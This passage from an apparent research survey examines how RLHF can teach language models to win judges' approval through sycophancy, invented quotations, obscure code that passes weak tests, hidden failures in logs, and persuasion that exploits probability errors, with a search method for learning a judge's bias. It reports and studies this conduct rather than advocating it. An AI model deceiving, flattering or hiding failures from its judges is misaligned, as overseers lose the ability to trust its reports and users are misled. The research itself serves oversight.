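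Training can amplify the feature only if it already occurs in some answers. Shapira and colleagues show that training barely changes a system that is already certain to correct a user's mistake, whatever the user seems to believe. Many rounds of training can gradually overcome this limit, since each round changes which answers the system produces in the next.

Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the team picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

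Judges can be biased in most comparisons without training passing that bias on to the model. When optimisation is weak, the effect of training depends on the average log odds across comparisons, which gives extreme cases a lot of weight. Suppose judges choose between a reply that agrees with a mistake and one that corrects it. They prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average then slightly favours the correction. This may not protect against errors about probability, because a neglected base rate is seldom obvious.

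### Learning a judge's bias from verdicts alone

Selection during training can find a judge's errors without a model of the judge. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that a persuader can also learn a judge's bias deliberately and efficiently. The persuader interacts with the same judge many times and sees only the judge's decisions. It knows the base rate and what the judge stands to gain or lose, but not how strongly the judge responds to evidence.

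The bias they study is the averaging kind of conservatism, with an unknown weight w on the correct new belief. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of claims are true and the judge accepts a claim at 50 per cent, the correct probability must be at least

30% + 20%/w.

If w is 0.7, a persuader that has the correct value can get 51 per cent of its claims accepted. A persuader that estimates w at 0.6 provides slightly more evidence than it needs to and gets 47 per cent accepted. One that estimates w at 0.8 provides slightly too little, and the judge rejects all its claims. Overestimating how easily the judge moves therefore lowers the acceptance rate far more than underestimating it does.

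Pan and colleagues build their method on this difference. The persuader starts with the most cautious assumption, that the judge will accept only proof, and raises its estimate of w in equal steps until the judge refuses a claim it was meant to accept. The value of w must then lie between the last two estimates. The persuader returns to the lower one and starts again with a step equal to the square of the previous step, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. In the example, three refusals are enough to place w between 0.66 and 0.72.

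The persuader loses about the same amount in each round of the search. Smaller steps mean more attempts, but the persuader loses less on each one, and only one attempt per round ends in a refusal. Six rounds locate w to within a millionth, and seven to within a trillionth. The total loss, compared with a persuader who knew w from the start, therefore grows only as log log T, where T is the number of claims. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values would take about 20 steps for a millionth and 40 for a trillionth, with a loss that grows as log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on log log T.

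In this case, the persuader learns how little evidence it needs to convince the judge. At the start of the search, the judge accepts only proven claims and every verdict is correct. By the end, about 41 per cent of accepted claims are false. Even so, Pan and colleagues show that persuasion never leaves this kind of judge worse off than no persuasion.

Base-rate neglect would not protect the judge in this way. A judge who gives the base rate half its weight also has a single threshold, so the same search should find it, and most of the claims accepted at that threshold are false. Pan and colleagues leave other biases to future work. They also leave out judges who respond inconsistently, which matters in practice because real judges vary from day to day and one stray refusal would mislead the search. Even so, the result shows that a system does not need to see the judge's reasoning to adapt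 to it.

### An experiment with paid judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at being right. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are very small by current standards.

The first model answered reading-comprehension questions about long texts from a collection called QuALITY. It chose one of two answers and argued for it. The judges were 35 people hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The second model wrote programs to solve coding problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes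 to decide whether each program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used three sources of reward. For the reading questions, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

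| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The false positive rate (last column) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The judges were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

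The judges' comments suggest how the models misled them. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code, which led judges to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One of its faulty programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, yet the judge could see its mistake.

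Most of this is false or hidden evidence, which could mislead a perfect reasoner too. The programming result comes closer to an error about probability. Faulty programs from the untrained model typically failed the judge's first test, so a pass was good evidence that a program worked. Training made faulty programs pass as well, so the likelihood ratio of a pass fell towards 1. The judges did not know which model had written a program, so they could not adjust for this. Some may also have treated four passes as independent evidence, although simple tests check many of the same things. Wen and colleagues did not ask them about this.

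The team also trained models by rewarding true correctness instead of imitations of human approval. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger rise in false positives, since the training method was otherwise the same.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll studied the code behind these results and challenged them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, they found, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained what a reader would need, it answered no for about 86 to 88 per cent of them. When they ran the original code themselves,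 the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy passed 70 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the choice of model or the wording of the instructions must also have contributed to the original pattern.

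In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the original study's three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, they found milder flaws, such as truncated problem descriptions in about a third of cases, but they would be surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately. A reward model that cannot see the story imitates people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. They also pointed out that many training pipelines shorten texts, and that they had never instructed their models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for it. They acknowledged room for debate about where unintended deception begins.

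The selection calculation fits both results. In the original setup, the texts were cut short, so the model usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it. Training could not raise accuracy much above chance, so the gain in reward had to come from more convincing arguments. With the full stories, correct answers reliably earned reward, and the model learned to give them. The dispute is therefore more about how often real training resembles the original setup than about whether training can find judges' errors. Developers can avoid cutting texts short more easily than they can avoid problems that are too hard for both the system and its judges. On those problems, training may only be able to make answers more convincing.

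The human judges in the original study could read the whole story, but only for three minutes. Arguments that had scored well with a reward model that lacked the story still persuaded them. Hurried people evidently overrate some of the same arguments as an uninformed reward model.

Higher accuracy also doesn't settle whether wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose that accuracy rises from 50 to 72 per cent while the share of wrong answers that judges accept rises from 47 to 70 per cent, as it did in the original study. Accepted wrong answers then fall from about 23 to 20 per cent of all answers, which is an improvement overall. But judges go from catching more than half of the wrong answers to catching fewer than a third. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy, so their rerun cannot rule this out.

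### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even unlimited time would not help a judge who cannot see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the judge reads only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge has to guess whether the assistant never tried it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

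Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, an untouched system 0, a failure that the log reports −6, and a hidden failure −8, because it takes longer to find. Half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is worth 2 on average and hiding failures is worth 1, so the assistant should install openly. Let p be the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure, rather than an untouched system, after seeing a silent log. The judge then values hiding failures at 5 − 4p on average. If p is below 75 per cent, this is more than the 2 for installing openly, and training will teach the assistant to hide its failures.

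Once the system has learned to hide failures, every silent log conceals one, so p should be 100 per cent. A judge who knew this would rate hiding at its true value of 1 and reward the open installation instead. The judge is again using an outdated figure, not misapplying Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues confirm that the problem disappears in general if the judge reasons perfectly and knows exactly what policy the system follows, conditions they consider unrealistic.

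They prove that the policy which looks best to the judge, whenever it differs from the truly best one, has at least one of two faults. The reasoning starts from an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. This means that the judge either overestimates the system's work more than before, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less. The second change is a problem here because the system does worse work to achieve it, which they call overjustification. In their example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a judge who is too sceptical assumes that nothing happened, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read.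 Telling judges to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

A training method that accounted for the judge's limited view could sometimes avoid both faults. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a version given the judge's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, that version could not learn from the verdicts how much the judge minded hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure.

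### Confident wording

Testing reward models can also show what training is likely to encourage in an answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Training on such rewards would encourage a system to state high confidence every time, which would give judges the uninformative anchor described earlier.

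The preference is less simple when confidence is expressed in words instead of a number. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human judges also disliked hedging and had no special liking for emphatic certainty. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's judges, who were told to reward humility, favored hedging. What judges overrate probably depends a good deal on the developer's instructions.

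Some of these preferences come from the reward model rather than from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as length, jargon and flattery, and found that their average correlation was 0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. New human verdicts would expose these mistakes, but not the dislike of hedging, because people shared it.

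### Ratings from users

Paid judges usually work from instructions, and developers can test them before hiring them. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button have no such instructions, and they often rate answers about their own beliefs, plans or feelings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it.

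In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

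Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. User ratings had helped to create the sycophancy, so they were unlikely to reveal it. The episode is good evidence that a deployed system can drift towards what its raters overvalue, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

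*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same danger with simulated users. One task was to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to hide the failure, as in Lang's work, by saying that the booking had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip.

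In a second task, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful urges. Only some of them rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage them and gave the others appropriate advice. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. Learning to tell one kind of judge from another goes beyond a fixed habit, but the model used only tactics that training had rewarded, so this is still exploitation in the weaker sense. The users were language models following instructions, and the cues about who was vulnerable were fairly plain, so the experiment cannot show how easily a model would pick out such people in real conversations.

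Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen's experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user ratings has misled people in practice, and doubt only that the experiment shows how much this happens with paid judges. The experiment doesn't fully separate users from paid judges, because one of its reward models was trained on the judgments of Chatbot Arena visitors, who had written their own questions.

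### Whether a model has learned a specific probability error

No published study seems to show a model learning to exploit a particular error about probability without being steered towards it. Researchers have mostly seen lies, pressure and selective truths emerge instead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8 per cent on a test about selling products, and unverified claims by 55.6 per cent. Both increases were much smaller on two other tests, where paltering rose by roughly 4 to 8 per cent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

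*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the economists' prosecutor. A model played a prosecutor and earned reward for moving a juror's belief towards conviction, while another model checked its arguments for 11 kinds of misconduct. Training greatly increased several kinds, including false information and misrepresentation, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. These tactics give the juror bad evidence. A model exploiting a probability error would instead give the juror sound evidence and rely on the juror to misjudge it, which an audit for false statements could miss.

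Other studies involve the relevant errors, but the researchers supplied them instead of leaving a model to find them through training. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the beliefs of biased judges, including judges who follow Grether's formula with exponents between 0.5 and 1.5. The researchers calculated the correct predictions and rewarded the model for matching them. This suggests that the errors are regular enough for a model to learn, but doesn't show whether a model would learn them without those rewards. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the researchers chose the argumentative styles meant to exploit anchoring and other biases. On one dataset in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, three out of four training responses to each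 question were biased, and models trained in the standard way gave the unbiased answer less than 2 per cent of the time. These models made the error themselves rather than using it against a judge.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could reward a model for getting claims accepted, let it present the same test result any number of times, and require every statement to be true. They could use Enke and Zimmermann's method of measuring correlation neglect to identify judges who count repeated evidence twice. If training made the model repeat results more with those judges but not with judges who allow for overlap, training would have found the error by selection. The researchers could then test for the stronger kind of exploitation by giving the trained model a judge prone to an error it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and seeing whether it changed its tactics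 to match that error.

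## What makes language models persuasive

A wrong answer wins approval only if it convinces a judge, however the system produced it. Some very large experiments have measured how well language models persuade people, and the results can be explained in two ways. A model may persuade people by supplying relevant facts that would also change a perfect reasoner's mind. Or it may persuade them because they make errors of judgement, such as counting a repetition as new evidence or taking a long answer for a well-founded one. The difference matters for oversight because informative arguments should work better for true answers than for false ones, while errors of judgement can help either.

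### Facts in bulk

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. No other strategy did as well, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction to simply be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

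The team then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

The researchers also optimised some models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, then used best-of-N sampling to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and made a small one, with 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. That rate comes from comparing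 strategies, so it is a rough guide at best, but the method seems to have done more than add claims. It may have favoured replies with better-chosen facts or more convincing presentation.

Accuracy fell further in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. The team estimated that these would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A listener would hear about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

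The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a large model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect on persuasion beyond adding to the total number of claims.

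### Faster than the best debaters

A later set of experiments compared models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare and to win. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems such as Claude Opus 4.1 moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching, which let the debaters see what the AI would have said in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

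The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited them to a similar length and speed. Normally, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Models seem to persuade people by informing them, but the listeners hardly distinguished accurate information from inaccurate. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the other party had lied or made things up.

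A person can fail to spot a false claim without making an error about probability. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, so even a perfect reasoner who could not check them would have given some weight to each one, including the false ones. It would be an error to keep giving claims the same weight if a model's accuracy fell to 70 per cent, and another case of relying on outdated figures.

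Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That last inference would be a mistake with the models in the 2025 experiments, which argued for both liberal and conservative positions. If a model can find a dozen supporting facts for either side, the number of facts is little evidence that the side is right, though the facts themselves may still be informative.

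Even if each claim adds a little, listeners may be making a mistake. Those with correlation neglect would give ten claims from one study as much weight as ten from separate studies. The researchers counted claims, not independent sources, so their results cannot show whether people were learning or neglecting correlation. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each new claim added less than the one before. People may have been allowing for overlap, or they may have stopped reading closely.

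### From opinions to facts

These experiments measured attitudes, and there is no correct attitude to a tax or a housing policy. Someone who moves 14 points towards a policy after hearing new arguments may have made no mistake. A judge in oversight usually has to decide whether something is true, such as whether a program works. The AI systems' effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. That fading matters less in oversight, because a judge's verdict enters the training data straight away.

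Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion on questions with right answers. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they paid human persuaders for succeeding. The table shows how many answers the quiz takers got right.

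| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was proportionally more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. People who worked alone got 29.8 per cent of answers wrong, and Claude's arguments for the right answer corrected about two-fifths of these mistakes. Its arguments for the wrong answer misled people on only about a fifth of the questions they would otherwise have got right. But there were more right answers to change than wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Averaged over both kinds of argument, people who talked with Claude got about 69 per cent right, compared with about 70 per cent for people who worked alone.

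True answers seem to lose their persuasive advantage over false ones when people know little about the question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave psychology students 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then had each student discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers assigned the model an answer to defend and allowed it to give false information. In one experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had been very unsure, and the model always argued against the student's answer. Students adopted the model's answer 76 per cent of the time when it was true and 82 per cent when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched without persuasion, but the students'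 average confidence also rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

Students judged the model's answers better when they knew more about the question. In their first conversations, about questions they had answered confidently, the model persuaded them 84 per cent of the time when its answer was true and 57 per cent when it was false. If half of a system's claims were true, about 60 per cent of the claims these students accepted would be true, compared with 48 per cent for the unsure students. Approval from judges who know little about a question may therefore carry almost no information about whether the answer is right.

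Jones and colleagues also varied the model's record in the first four conversations and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. The table shows how often students then adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. In the last two rows, the students had been confident and correct, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

| The student's own answer | Told the correct answers? | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
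|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the model's credibility. Judges of AI outputs seldom receive feedback, so their situation is closer to the second and fourth rows. These students failed to learn the base rate of correct advice from this model, and they probably had no way to learn it. Liu's quiz takers did a little better. Their acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not clearly change. They knew more of the answers to begin with, which probably helped them notice its errors.

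Stating the wrong answer without giving reasons persuaded 17 per cent of the confident students, while a conversation persuaded 42 per cent. The conversation therefore accounted for most of the persuasion, but it could contain invented facts as well as misleading reasoning, and a perfect reasoner might have believed some of those facts. The tactic most strongly associated with success was flattery, which is neither information nor an error about probability.

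### Reading confidence off the wording

Judges who cannot check an answer look for signs of reliability in how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers to questions, with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Few participants could check the answers. When participants overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right only a third of the time.

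The models' internal probabilities helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, a model's probability was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so most of the information the models had about their own reliability did not reach readers.

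In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence and ranged from about 9 words to about 100. Neither feature depended on whether the answer was correct. People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

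Because the researchers had set the length, a long explanation was about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and it should not have changed the reader's estimate. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's style can exploit a misjudgement of probability, although the misjudgement does not exactly match any of the five errors. The readers may have been using a rule that works with people, since someone who can explain an answer at length usually knows more than someone who cannot. The rule is unreliable for language models because they can write at length about anything.

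Confident wording seems to explain little of why language models are generally more persuasive than people, although telling a reader "I am sure" does raise the reader's estimate of one answer. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than its human rivals, and their statistical analysis attributed about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point advantage to these words. But DeepSeek v3, which they tested in a follow-up, used such words more than Claude and was less persuasive overall. In the political experiments of 2026, the AI systems used fewer of these words than people did and were still more persuasive.

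*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of presentation from that of evidence. In its experiment, 320 people each saw a table of facts about a person, along with a model's prediction, for example that a student would pass a course. Some saw nothing else, and others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone could see the same facts, so the explanation added an interpretation but little new evidence. People with explanations followed the model somewhat more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

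That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model was right about 70 per cent of the time. If an explanation made people follow it 5 percentage points more often in every case, they would gain 3.5 points of accuracy on its correct predictions and lose 1.5 on its mistakes. The net gain of 2 points would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. If the model were right only 30 per cent of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy by 2 points.

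### Models trained in persuasion games

Two groups have trained models in games that resemble the economists' prosecutor and judge. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for claims taken from collections of human debates, while another, Llama-3.1-8B, reported how far it agreed. The persuader received a higher reward the further it moved its audience in the desired direction. This training made a model of 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to other audience models.

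The persuader targeted only an audience model, Llama, and never a person. Forty-five people read transcripts and judged that the model's reactions mostly moved in a sensible direction by a sensible amount. This supports using the model as a substitute for a reasonable listener, but makes it unsuitable for studying human error. A persuader that practises on a reasonable audience has little opportunity to learn what misleads people who reason badly, and what it learns about Llama's peculiarities may not work on people.

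In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, small models practised persuading simulated judges with evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. Models that practised on a mixture of judges, including some who neglected base rates or over-reacted to evidence, later changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that practised only on Bayesian judges, even when the judge was GPT-5-mini. The examples the researchers examined suggest that these models had learned ordinary skills, such as stressing causal links, anticipating objections and handling weak evidence with care, rather than ways to exploit errors. Practising on a varied audience could teach these skills even if nobody in it made mistakes about probability.

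### Separating information from error

The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. The volume of information they give is the best-supported source of models' persuasiveness, at least for political opinions, and it explains why slowing the models down removed their advantage over people. But this information persuades listeners who mostly cannot tell whether it is true or how much of it overlaps. The experiments on explanations show that presentation also has a separate, apparently smaller effect. Nobody has measured how much of a model's persuasiveness comes from base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy or correlation neglect.

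A manipulative tactic that a language model uses often may have no effect, so measuring tactics and effects separately is useful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model, measures both how often a model uses such tactics and how much it changes beliefs and decisions, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. But a model that uses a tactic usually supplies facts in the same message, so a link between the tactic and the listener's decision does not show whether the tactic or the facts influenced the decision.

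To isolate errors about probability, a study would have to keep the evidence the same and vary how judges see it. To test for correlation neglect, researchers could vary the number of independent sources separately from the number of statements.

| What the judge reads | Correct probability | Judge who counts statements |
|---|---|---|
| One source, one statement | 67% | 67% |
| One source, three statements | 67% | 89% |
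| Three sources, three statements | 89% | 89% |
| Three sources, one combined statement | 89% | 67% |

The political experiments compared something like the first row with a mixture of the second and third. The second and fourth rows are the informative ones because the two kinds of judge give different answers there.

Testing for base-rate neglect requires a similar comparison. Researchers could give every judge the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and tell half of them that 10 per cent of such claims are true and the other half that 50 per cent are. The correct probabilities are then 31 and 80 per cent, so a persuader that did equally well with both groups would be benefiting from base-rate neglect. To test for the conjunction fallacy, researchers could add details that make a story more vivid without making it more likely.

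As in the training experiment proposed earlier, every statement offered as evidence would have to be true. Researchers would also need to know whether each claim was true, and judges would have to report probabilities, because a verdict alone does not show whether a judge was 55 or 95 per cent confident. Researchers could then let a model choose how to present the evidence and compare the results with those from a neutral summary of the same facts. If judges accepted more false claims after seeing the model's version, the difference would come from its presentation, and the comparisons above would help to identify which error it had exploited.

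## Whether an opposing AI or independent research corrects the judge

In most of the persuasion experiments, people heard only one side. A developer could instead have a second AI system argue against the first, or give judges time to look things up. Either could expose a wrong answer, but only if the judge recognises the mistake.

### Why debate should favour the truth

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. In training, the winner earns the reward, so each system gains by finding flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A judge who would never find the flaw in a long argument may see it once someone points it out.

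An objection is weak evidence by itself that a claim is false, because a system rewarded for winning will object to true claims too. Suppose the opponent has a sound objection to every false claim and an unsound one to every true claim, and judges accept 80 per cent of the sound objections and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. A judge who starts at even odds and accepts an objection should put the odds that the claim is false at 8 to 3, a probability of 73 per cent. If training makes the unsound objections as convincing as the sound ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the judge should stay at even odds.

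### Debates about a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first experiments, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success when the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge. Judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. Khan and colleagues (2024) confirmed this with language models as debaters. Their human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

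Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more capable, because they agreed with it more often. An opponent can therefore make persuasive skill useful to the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes in Michael's consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This likely explains the difference, since an opposing debater who has read the same story can bring that evidence back.

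This kind of help may not carry over to errors about probability. The debaters supplied parts of a text that the judges lacked, whereas people who neglect a base rate usually have the number in front of them. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters could, judges who had the debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

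The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it is, because the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends a fairer comparison with open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it has chosen itself. If the system is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the experimenters assign the answer.

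### Debates about disputed and unfamiliar facts

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a lone consultant in another 448. It could cite reference sources, and the participants could ask it questions.

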